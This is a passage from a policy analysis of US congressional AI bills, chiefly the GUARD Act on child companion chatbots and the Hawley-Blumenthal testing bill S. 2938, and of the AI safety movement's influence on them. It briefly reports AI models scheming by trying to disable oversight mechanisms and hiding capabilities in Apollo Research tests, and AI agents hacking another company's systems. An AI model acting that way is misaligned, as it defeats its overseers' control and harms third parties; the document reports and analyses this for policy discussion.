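If a court treated the failure as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250,000, which a large company could ignore. The larger penalty for multiple violations might put a small developer out of business.

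### Child-safety groups led the campaign

Most of the supporters the sponsors name are organisations that protect children or fight sexual abuse. RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, endorsed the bill and took part in its launch. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025) adds the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), the National Parents Union and the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group. The day before the committee vote, NCOSE (2026) joined RAINN in urging Congress to pass the bill as its sponsors proposed it.

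A wider group supported the House version, which Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced on the day of the committee vote. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Foushee's office, quotes the Young People's Alliance, the Alliance for a Better Future and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. It also cites a June 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association. The association warned that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding, and may trust characters that present themselves as friends or mentors.

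None of these named supporters focuses mainly on catastrophic harm from AI, and the sponsors did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control in their statements for the bill. AI safety groups may still have helped, since the Tech Oversight Project counts more than 60 supporting organisations without listing them, and a group can lobby for a bill without endorsing it publicly. But the parents, the lawsuits and long-established child-safety groups are enough to explain the known history of the GUARD Act.

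When the bill left committee, it had 20 sponsors. Seven were Republicans, including Hawley, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Mike Lee of Utah. Their support shows that regulating AI companies is respectable among Republican senators when the subject is children, but it does not show what those senators think of people who warn about extinction.

### Civil-liberties groups object to the definition

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, has opposed both versions. It says the original could have covered nearly every AI-powered chatbot or search tool. It acknowledges that the committee narrowed the bill but still finds the definition of an AI companion unclear. For example, a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to a frustrated customer might count as a companion because it deals with emotions.

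This example is weaker than it looks. The bill exempts software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose, so a simple refund chatbot would be exempt. The exemption might not cover the many customer-service chatbots now built on general language models, because a customer may be able to lead them to unrelated topics. But even those chatbots would be companions only if they also simulated a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, which most customer-service chatbots don't do.

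ChatGPT is a much harder case, and it matters more because it was involved in Adam Raine's death, one of the two that did most to inspire the bill. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT mainly as a companion, but users confide in it, and it responds to their feelings. If it counts as an AI companion, OpenAI would have to exclude even teenagers who only want help with algebra. If it does not, the ban would not apply to it, and OpenAI would have no duty under the bill to find out which users were minors, although the criminal offences would still apply.

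Duball reports that Hawley told the committee the bill would not ban chatbots altogether and that companies could still offer ones designed for children, for learning and leisure. He called the bill "very modest" and said that its sponsors "could've gone a lot broader". OpenAI could perhaps give teenagers a version of ChatGPT that avoids emotional conversation. But it would need to know which users were teenagers, and a chatbot that refuses to talk with an unhappy child about their feelings could also do harm.

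Foushee, who supports the bill, says in her press release that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", which is a broader ban than the bill contains. Her remark has no legal force, but it makes Hawley's assurance less convincing, especially to anyone who suspects that the ban on companions is a first step.

The critics also predict that companies will be overly cautious. The Record quotes an EFF post from before the vote, which argued that companies facing legal uncertainty "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely. The larger fines strengthen this argument, especially for small developers with few lawyers. But companies want young users, and the biggest ones can afford to design separate products for them. The Tech Oversight Project points out that Character.AI was already restricting minors' access to companion chatbots, so the ban would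 change less for at least one leading company than the critics suggest.

### Age checks affect adults too

To keep children out, a company has to ask every user of a companion chatbot for proof of age. EFF objects that millions of Americans lack current government identification, an account at a major bank or reliable access to the digital alternatives. Others have the documents but understandably don't want a record connecting their name to intimate conversations, such as those about an illness or a failing marriage.

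To limit the danger, the bill would let companies collect only the data they needed for checking age, require them to encrypt it when sending it, and forbid them to sell it or keep it longer than necessary. They also could not hire an age-checking firm with close ties to a hostile country such as China or Russia. These rules would reduce the risk of theft but not remove it, since hackers can steal data while a company lawfully holds it. The bill would let a company hire an outside firm to check ages but forbid the company to share age data with "any other entity", so the outside firm would apparently have to collect the data itself.

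After the committee narrowed the bill's age checks, some critics still attacked the much wider checks in the original. Miranda Nazzaro's report on the vote quotes an objection to "mandating government ID or equivalent age verification" for any American who wants to use a chatbot. The new text requires proof of age only for companion chatbots and accepts several substitutes for government ID. The objection still applies to adults who use companion chatbots.

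Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a less intrusive system. A parent would mark a phone or computer as a child's in its settings, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content. Apps would treat all other users as adults without asking for proof, whereas the GUARD Act treats users as minors until they prove otherwise. Ambrose's system protects adults' privacy better, but it would fail children whose parents never changed the setting, some of whom may be those who most need protection.

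### Parents would have no say

The GUARD Act would not let parents give their children permission to use the chatbots it restricts. EFF imagines a family that wants an isolated teenager to practise conversation with a chatbot, and a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. EFF also complained that the original bill gave users no way to appeal if a company wrongly classified them as minors. The committee did not add parental consent or an appeal process.

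*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, likewise accuses the bill of "cutting parents out of the equation". Ambrose, who works at ITIF, prefers the approach of the rival CHATBOT Act, though she considers it flawed too. That bill, by Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

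The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced in 2025, would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's permission. Opponents argue in R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* that this would weaken privacy, because parents would have to prove both identity and guardianship and companies would collect even more sensitive data. They cite a Duke University analysis in which more than four in five companies said that hackers had attacked them. Reliable parental consent therefore requires more checks on families. The GUARD Act avoids that problem because it doesn't let parents give permission.

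Whether a ban that parents can't lift is reasonable depends on how dangerous AI companions are. The law doesn't let parents consent to their children buying cigarettes, because the harm is well established. The evidence on AI companions so far consists largely of individual tragedies and warnings from psychologists. This evidence justifies strong safeguards, but the ban needs better evidence than its sponsors have offered.

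### The courts may decide the free-speech question

The bill appears to be written with a constitutional challenge in mind. Its findings describe protecting children from companions as a "compelling governmental interest", a phrase from the test that courts apply to laws restricting speech because of its content. To pass that test, a law must also be narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts no more speech than it needs to. The committee's changes help the bill meet that requirement. The committee also added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

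Guidance from existing cases is mixed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, but that law concerned material that states may keep from children, which many conversations with an AI companion don't contain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Garcia's lawsuit declined to rule, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agree, the objection becomes much weaker.

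Blumenthal has so far responded mainly by attacking the companies. He warned the committee that their "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would invoke the First Amendment. He may be right, but this does not answer the objection, which EFF would make whatever the companies wanted. The rule against posing as a human or a licensed therapist is easier to defend than the ban, because it restricts deception and leaves people free to use the product.

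### The smaller bills

The *AI LEAD Act* would make it easier to sue AI developers. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced it in September 2025. Someone injured by a car with faulty brakes can sue the manufacturer under product liability law, but courts have not settled whether the same law covers AI software. Unlike the GUARD Act, which gives families no right to sue, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings.

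Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. In principle this applies to a catastrophe as well as to a single death, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a twentieth of it. The bill is therefore better suited to injuries that happen one person at a time than to catastrophes.

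The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* has the clearest link to the safety movement's concerns. Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Hawley. It would bar employers from punishing workers who report security failures, legal violations or serious dangers that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes or other violations, but an AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supports the bill.

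Grassley's bill responds to complaints from inside the AI industry. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and they listed human extinction among the possible dangers. The bill would give them part of what they wanted. This fits the credit version of the toxicity claim, in which the movement's ideas spread while others get the credit. But Grassley had already championed whistleblowers for decades, so the letter may have led him to extend that work to AI.

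Husted's *CHAT Act* would require companion chatbots to check users' ages, obtain a parent's consent before a minor could use them and alert the parent if the child talked about suicide. It would also block minors from sexually explicit companions. In July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced another bill on companion chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children.

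Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many workers they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. The bill would not restrict layoffs. Its main difficulty is that employers would have to say why they cut a job, and a company that cuts staff after a bad year while also adopting AI could give either reason.

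### Sorting the bills by the harm they address

The table separates the catastrophic risks that most concern the safety movement from present harm, meaning injuries and losses that people already report.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Federal testing of the largest models | Both |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley | No retaliation against workers who report dangers | Both |
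| AI LEAD Act | Durbin, Hawley | Product liability for AI systems | Both in principle, mainly present harm in practice |
| GUARD Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | No AI companions for minors | Present harm |
| CHAT Act | Husted | Parental consent for companion chatbots | Present harm |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley, Warner | Reports on layoffs due to AI | Present harm |

No bill in the table deals only with catastrophic risk. S. 2938 comes closest, but it would have the government study job losses and civil liberties as well as superintelligence.

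A bill on present harm is weak evidence about the safety movement's reputation because senators would probably treat it the same way whether or not that reputation was toxic. If a bill to protect children from chatbots had a 90% chance of winning the Judiciary Committee's approval in either case, its approval would not be evidence about the movement's reputation. The real chances may differ slightly, but a toxic reputation would be hard to use against such a bill because few people would believe that Megan Garcia was a front for effective altruist billionaires.

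For the same reason, the GUARD Act would be a poor comparison if S. 2938 failed. If the policy version of the toxicity claim is right, chatbot bills should do better than bills on frontier AI. But the GUARD Act also involves identifiable victims, organised parents and a remedy that voters can easily understand, while S. 2938 would give a federal department access to companies' most valuable secrets. Any of these differences could explain why the GUARD Act did better. The whistleblower bill is a slightly better test because people who feared extinction helped create the demand for it, although a Republican who supports it can say he is simply protecting workers who tell the truth.

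## Did the sponsors of the evaluation bill draw on the safety movement's work?

They probably did, at least indirectly. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, deals with dangers that AI safety researchers brought to public attention, and its wording in one place is nearly the same as theirs. Both sponsors had also heard from leading safety researchers at a 2023 Senate hearing. But no known evidence shows who drafted the bill or whether an outside group helped, and much of its design could have come from the two senators' own framework, published in September 2023.

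The table grades six kinds of evidence. "Documented" means public records show a connection with the safety movement. "Compatible" means the evidence fits a connection about as well as it fits other explanations.

| Evidence | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the bill | Documented for scheming, compatible for the rest | A 2024 safety paper contains almost the same phrase |
| Hearings | Documented contact, compatible with influence | Safety researchers testified to both senators in 2023 |
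| Staff | Documented for 2023, not found for 2025 | Blumenthal had a funded fellow two years before the bill |
| Endorsements in the sponsors' release | Not found | Hawley's release names no supporters |
| Lobbying | Documented after introduction, not found before | A safety group reported lobbying on the bill in 2026 |
| Senators' statements about advice | Not found | Their launch statements mention no advisers |

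### The wording of S. 2938

The bill's definition of scheming is the clearest link to the safety movement's work. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, published experiments in which it gave leading models a goal and told them to pursue it. Some of the models tried to disable the mechanisms for overseeing them. Apollo described scheming as AI agents covertly pursuing the wrong goals while "hiding their true capabilities and objectives". S. 2938 gives "hiding its true capabilities and objectives" as its first example of scheming. Two writers are much less likely to choose the same phrase independently than a single word such as "deceive".

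This suggests where the phrase came from but not how it reached the bill. An advocate may have supplied it, or a staff member may have read the paper or news coverage of it. By then the term had also spread beyond safety groups. Less than two weeks before Hawley introduced the bill, OpenAI published joint research with Apollo on detecting scheming.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in S. 2938 had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made companies report on models above that size. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined the same figure with a minimum training cost of $100 million. All three texts refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The drafters of S. 2938 almost certainly copied this wording from one of the two earlier texts or from a text based on them.

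Critics would still credit the threshold to the safety movement. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a hostile essay on the blog From the New World, quotes an article that calls the executive order's reporting thresholds a product of "doomer thought". The same article claims that the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, drafted SB 1047 "in all but name". Even if both claims are right, they are weak evidence about S. 2938, because anyone can copy a number from a presidential order without knowing who first proposed it. By September 2025 the threshold was common in American proposals. Newsom signed SB 53, a California law that used it, on the day Hawley introduced his bill.

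Other parts of S. 2938 could also have come from Biden's order. The order addressed models that might evade human control or oversight through deception, which resembles the bill's definitions of scheming and superintelligence. It also required the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether AI could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but anyone drafting a bill could still consult its text.

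The sponsors also did not need the safety movement to suggest the Energy Department. The TEST AI Act, an earlier bipartisan proposal from senators, would have used the department's expertise and computing resources to test AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, developed it in discussions with the department, NIST and national laboratories including Los Alamos and Sandia, according to his office.

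S. 2938 has much less in common with the movement's own model legislation. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws, published a model bill in April 2024. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a hostile account, describes the bill as creating an agency that would issue permits for AI development and could stop research on a model that proved too capable. The agency's head could also shut down the whole frontier industry for six months.

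The centre revised its model bill a year later. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, described the new version in a 2025 fundraising appeal as more "Republican-friendly". It required private audits and let a small government office block a model's release if an audit was unsatisfactory. S. 2938 does not let anyone block a model for failing a test. It also omits the liability rules the centre wanted and leaves the monitoring of AI hardware to a later plan. If the drafters consulted the centre's text, they left out most of it.

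Hawley and Blumenthal chose to include loss of control in their bill, although a narrower bill would have been easier to defend against the "doomer" label. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, and three colleagues introduced a narrower bill on advanced AI in December 2024. Green-Lowe complained that it covered only weapons of mass destruction and did nothing about AI whose goals conflict with human values.

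### What safety researchers told the senators in 2023

On 25 July 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal led a hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal was its chair and Hawley its senior Republican. All three witnesses warned of catastrophic harm: Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

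Amodei's advice comes closest to the bill. He said powerful models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government security specialists. S. 2938 provides for both kinds of test, but it only requires developers to take part, not their models to pass. Amodei also asked for more money for NIST, but the senators chose a different agency and gave it no money.

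Russell proposed a kill switch that would shut down an AI system if it broke into other computers or copied itself. The bill counts interference with a shutdown mechanism as loss of control, and the department would have to analyse "self-replication capabilities" in its plan for Congress. Russell also wanted companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules, but S. 2938 would not require this.

Bengio called for internationally coordinated regulation and much more safety research. The bill contains nothing on international coordination, and MIRI later regretted this gap, among others.

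None of these proposals appears in S. 2938 in the form the witness gave it, and testing a dangerous product before sale is an obvious idea that governments already apply to medicines and aircraft. The hearing therefore doesn't show that the witnesses shaped particular clauses. But Hawley knew from it who was making these arguments, and he still took them seriously in the bill he introduced two years later. That counts against the policy version of the toxicity claim, which implies that he would have kept away from them.

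### The senators' own framework

Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework for AI legislation. Companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. To get one, they would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before deployment and reporting "adverse incidents". The framework also covered legal liability, exports to hostile countries, transparency and the protection of children.

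Much of S. 2938 could have come from this page. The bill also sets conditions that developers must meet before deployment, and its central term is "adverse AI incident". Its permanent plan would have to recommend "licensing requirements", so the senators had postponed their original idea rather than abandoned it. They had also kept working together on AI. Axios noted that they had introduced a bill to protect content creators from AI in July 2025, two months before S. 2938. They did not need a safety group to bring them together or to interest them in testing.

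However, the framework does not explain the bill's more unusual contents, since it did not mention scheming, superintelligence, nationalization or a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its example of a sophisticated model was GPT-4, whereas the opening of S. 2938 refers to the prospect of AI with "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Somebody added this material in the two years between the documents. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that the senators had never published legislation to flesh out their framework, so there is no published intermediate draft to show when this happened.

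The bill's basic design most likely came from the framework, and much of its list of dangers from safety research. The concerns about jobs, competition and civil liberties fit the senators' long-standing complaints about large technology companies, so they need not have come from either source.

### Where the idea of licensing came from

Tracing S. 2938 back to the framework would not rule out the safety movement's influence if the movement had inspired the framework in 2023.

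There is some evidence that they did. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND whom it calls a well-known effective altruist, circulated a detailed licensing proposal in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He had good reason to approach the offices most active on AI, including Blumenthal's, though 40 staff members would represent at most about 7% of the 535 offices in Congress. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, though RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations.

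AI companies were publicly making the same proposal. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* records that Microsoft wanted licences for operators of the most powerful models and that Sam Altman called for an agency to license the development of large ones. Altman made his case to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee in May 2023, four months before the framework appeared. Critics suspected him of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

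Anthropic, the company most closely associated with effective altruism, did not support licensing. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". His objection makes it hard to treat licensing as simply the movement's policy.

Altman's testimony is the more likely direct source, because the two senators certainly heard it, whereas nobody has shown that Alstott's proposal reached them. But the industry had ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and some people at the leading AI companies were effective altruists. A senator who took an idea from OpenAI in 2023 might have been taking it indirectly from the safety movement. He might equally have got it from existing law, since governments already license nuclear power stations and approve medicines.

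### Staff paid by outside funders

Of the two sponsors, only Blumenthal is known to have had a Horizon fellow. According to Politico, the fellow was working on AI in his office in October 2023, a month after the framework came out, and had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plans, but said the senator "makes his own, independent decisions on policy". An Open Philanthropy web page had said that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", so it is reasonable to suspect that this one was.

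This is weak evidence about a bill that appeared two years later. Fellows could extend their placements for another year, and an office could hire one permanently, as the Senate Commerce Committee did. But there is no known evidence that a Horizon fellow, or one with similar funding, worked in either sponsor's office when staff were drafting S. 2938. Hawley, the lead sponsor, is also not among the senators Politico identified as having a fellow.

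### What the sponsors and supporters said

The press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office names no supporting organisation and quotes the two senators, neither of whom says whom he consulted. A description of the bill that Axios obtained contrasts it with a "hands-off approach" to AI but does not identify the source of its provisions. Blumenthal was much more open about the origins of the GUARD Act, which he traced to the hearing with bereaved parents.

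Hawley does not seem to have had a rule against appearing alongside AI safety groups. He and Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in the same month as S. 2938. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists Encode AI among the bill's endorsers, together with trial lawyers, Fairplay and other child protection groups. Encode campaigns on catastrophic risk as well as present harms, and it co-sponsored SB 1047. Durbin was the lead sponsor and his office may have chosen the list, so the list shows only that Hawley accepted the association with Encode.

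Supporters of S. 2938 have not claimed any part in writing it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". The MIRI author who endorsed it wrote that its mention of nationalization "demonstrates the authors are taking superintelligence seriously". The MIRI author was inferring the drafters' views from the text, and so probably had not helped with the bill.

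Shortly before, however, in the summer of 2025, Hawley and Americans for Responsible Innovation had both opposed a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes the group's Chris MacKenzie, who recalled Hawley as one of the first lawmakers to say "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". Their shared opposition gave them an obvious reason to talk, but MacKenzie does not say that his group advised Hawley on the evaluation bill or any other.

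### Lobbying on S. 2938

At least one safety group has lobbied Congress on the bill. The AI Policy Network named S. 2938 in a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that it signed on 20 April. In the report, the group also lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and includes "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" among its concerns. The group's head of government affairs is Mark Beall, the former Defense Department official whom VentureBeat interviewed.

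The group's six lobbyists include Ethan Saxon, once Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff. He may well know whom to call in the office, but the filing comes more than six months after the bill's introduction, so it is evidence of support for an existing text. Lobbyists have to disclose the bills and issues they work on and the chambers they contact, but not which senators they met or what they asked for. If the AI Policy Network had helped with an early draft, before the bill had a number, it could have described the work with a phrase such as "issues related to artificial intelligence policy", which appears in this filing.

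Another of the six lobbyists is Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. He became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, in October 2025, according to the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). Dean Ball, a critic of S. 2938, joined the same team as a visiting fellow. Working for a group that warns about uncontrolled superintelligence did not prevent Stewart from holding a prominent position on Trump's side of politics. His case is further evidence against the policy version of the toxicity claim, though it is not enough to settle the question.

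Other groups had different priorities. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, lists the GUARD Act, the bill on AI-related job losses and several measures on chip exports. It does not list S. 2938, although the bill was then new. The Alliance's sister organisation warns about both existential threats and present harms, so the GUARD Act had some help from people who worry about catastrophe. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, but it campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which goes far beyond S. 2938.

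People concerned about catastrophe also lobbied on the senators' earlier framework. ProPublica's database lists a 2023 lobbying engagement that covered both legislation based on the framework and "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". The client may have been the Center for AI Policy. The engagement also covered the AI Labeling Act, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* shows that the centre lobbied on that act the same year. But many groups could have been interested in the act, and lobbying on the framework does not prove that the client helped to write it.

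### What shared wording and missing credit can prove

Shared wording in the publicity for S. 2938 could easily mislead readers about who wrote what. Axios reported that developers would have to submit information and "could not deploy until complying with its requirements". Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that developers "could not deploy new models until complying with its requirements". The group probably read the article, or both borrowed from the senators' own description of the bill. A reader who saw only these two sentences might instead conclude that the group wrote the article, or that Axios wrote the group's text.

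A bill can resemble an earlier text because one influenced the other, because both copied a third, or because the subject has only one convenient vocabulary. Anyone who wants to regulate AI that escapes its operators' control will probably write "loss of control". Unusual phrases are better evidence of borrowing, so the match with Apollo's paper is stronger evidence than the threshold, even though the threshold's wording matches earlier laws more closely. Even an unusual phrase identifies only a probable source, and it does not show that anyone from the safety movement met the sponsors.

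Missing credit is equally hard to interpret, because much of this work is deliberately kept private. Green-Lowe says that three congressional offices accepted his centre's edits to their bills, but that identifying them would be "a serious breach of DC norms". S. 2938 cannot be one of those bills, since all three belonged to the previous Congress, but they show that a safety group can change a bill without leaving any public sign. Alstott likewise asked the recipients of his licensing proposal to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the document was unfinished.

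Green-Lowe reports that three sponsors of other bills named his centre in their press releases and printed its endorsement in full. He was asking for donations to keep the centre open, so he had a reason to present his work favourably, but press releases are easy to check. They suggest that at least some sponsors did not find the movement too embarrassing to name.

Hawley thanked nobody in his press release, so his silence about safety groups does not show that he was hiding where his ideas came from. It would support the credit version of the toxicity claim if he had thanked churches and unions but left out safety groups that had helped him. The bill does show that a populist Republican was willing to use the movement's ideas.

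## Why do populist Republicans back these bills?

Hawley leads most of the bills and usually defends them by talking about jobs, children, electricity costs and the power of large technology companies. He says much less about catastrophe, and in September 2026 he declined to judge whether AI threatens human existence. Some conservative groups do argue to Republicans that it does. A few of these groups have roots in the safety movement, but the best known of those few became a conservative group only in April 2026, more than six months after Hawley introduced his testing bill.

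### Jobs, children and the power of technology companies

The Trichordist's *Senator Josh @HawleyMO Throws Down on Big Tech’s Copyright Theft* (2025), a post on a blog about artists' rights, reproduces a speech that Hawley gave shortly before he introduced S. 2938. In it, he treated inspection mainly as a way to keep watch on powerful companies. He wanted officials to inspect every frontier model and find out what "the tech titans" were planning. He also demanded that companies report every time they replace a worker with a machine, and he called the protection of children the "lodestar" for AI rules.

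*AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026) begins with Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000 people. The town council approved a $6 billion data centre despite residents' questions about power bills and water, and a few weeks later voters removed every council member who was up for re-election. The article then discusses jobs, data centres and safety, but its discussion of safety covers only what chatbots do to children. Hawley fears that a few people will use AI to rule the rest, although the title sounds like a warning about losing control of AI.

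He accuses technology companies of wanting "technocratic oligarchy" and says that a country governed by experts is not a republic. His targets in this article are venture capitalists, engineers and Big Tech, and he does not mention effective altruism. But the same hostility could easily extend to a movement of researchers with billionaire donors.

In a February 2026 interview, *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, Compact's interviewer asked Hawley to name the greatest risks from AI. He left the technical and national security risks to others in the room and put job losses first. His argument was partly political, that people without work of their own lack the independence citizens of a republic need. It was also religious. He cited the Christian principles of the dignity of the individual, the sanctity of labour and the priority of the poor, and said he was nervous about enthusiasts for artificial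 general intelligence who hope to live forever. His objection would apply even if such a system worked, whereas safety researchers mostly fear that it will go wrong.

Josh Hawley's conversations with bereaved parents hardened his view that Congress must act, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). He also told Axios that Republicans should be the party of working people and vulnerable children. The article calls him a potential presidential candidate in 2028, so ambition may be another motive. A senator hoping to run for president would be unlikely to choose an issue he expected to disgrace him among Republicans, so Hawley's choice is some evidence against the policy version of the toxicity claim. But he talks to voters about utility bills and children, which is also consistent with the credit version.

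Hawley's language was more alarming in a letter he and Blumenthal sent to congressional leaders in September 2026. In the letter, which Solender quotes, they warned of AI agents that could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" and said Congress could not put off legislating on frontier AI much longer, though their example was hacking that had already happened.

### A liability bill for AI agents

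On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Several AI executives had recently warned that their technology could threaten humanity. According to MeriTalk, Hawley said he did not know whether they were right. He wanted to discuss how to make companies pay for harm, not "all of this talk about the end of the world". He also objected to companies that call their products uncontrollable while avoiding responsibility for them.

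Hawley also said "no, no, no" to proposals that, by his account, would exempt AI companies from antitrust law, let them work together and give them a part in writing the rules. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they make, so AI companies might need an exemption to slow down together. Many safety researchers would welcome a joint slowdown because they think competition makes companies careless, but Hawley regards such cooperation as collusion.

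Hawley's own proposal was liability, which he had set out in the Washington Post the day before. On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards. In the Post, Hawley had proposed charges only against companies that knew. The broader wording is an improvement, because a company liable only for what it knew would have a reason not to test its agents.

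Accounts differ on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), wrote on 9 November that they had announced it, and treated it as a proposal that has not passed.

Some conservatives dislike the idea. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares it to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers escape in one of its cars, and argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in a race with China. The comparison fits cases where a criminal orders an agent to hack somebody, but not cases where an agent hacks without being told to, because a car doesn't start a robbery on its own. The worry about China is more serious,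 although the bill would require only reasonable safeguards, which would give a careful developer a defence.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at the hearing, wanted to go further than Hawley. He said that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists four other witnesses, three of them from the safety movement: Chris Painter of METR, which measures what AI models can do; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. A subcommittee's chair normally chooses most of the witnesses, so Hawley was apparently willing to appear with them in public.

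Hawley kept returning to liability rather than simply adopting Hobbhahn's and Painter's advice. Hobbhahn asked Congress to require evaluations while companies develop models and use them internally, and to make companies preserve the written reasoning that agents produce as they work. Painter wanted more public information about incidents and models' abilities, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

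### Humans First and its letter to Trump

In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters asked him for a stricter rule than anything in S. 2938, Hawley's testing bill, in a letter organised by the conservative campaign group Humans First. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* quotes the letter's demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies deploy them. S. 2938 has no approval step. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* quotes a passage warning that companies might themselves use dangerous systems, a risk MIRI thought S. 2938 neglected.

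The signatories included Steve Bannon, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for AI regulation for years. People from the safety movement therefore signed alongside Trump's allies and listed their own organisations.

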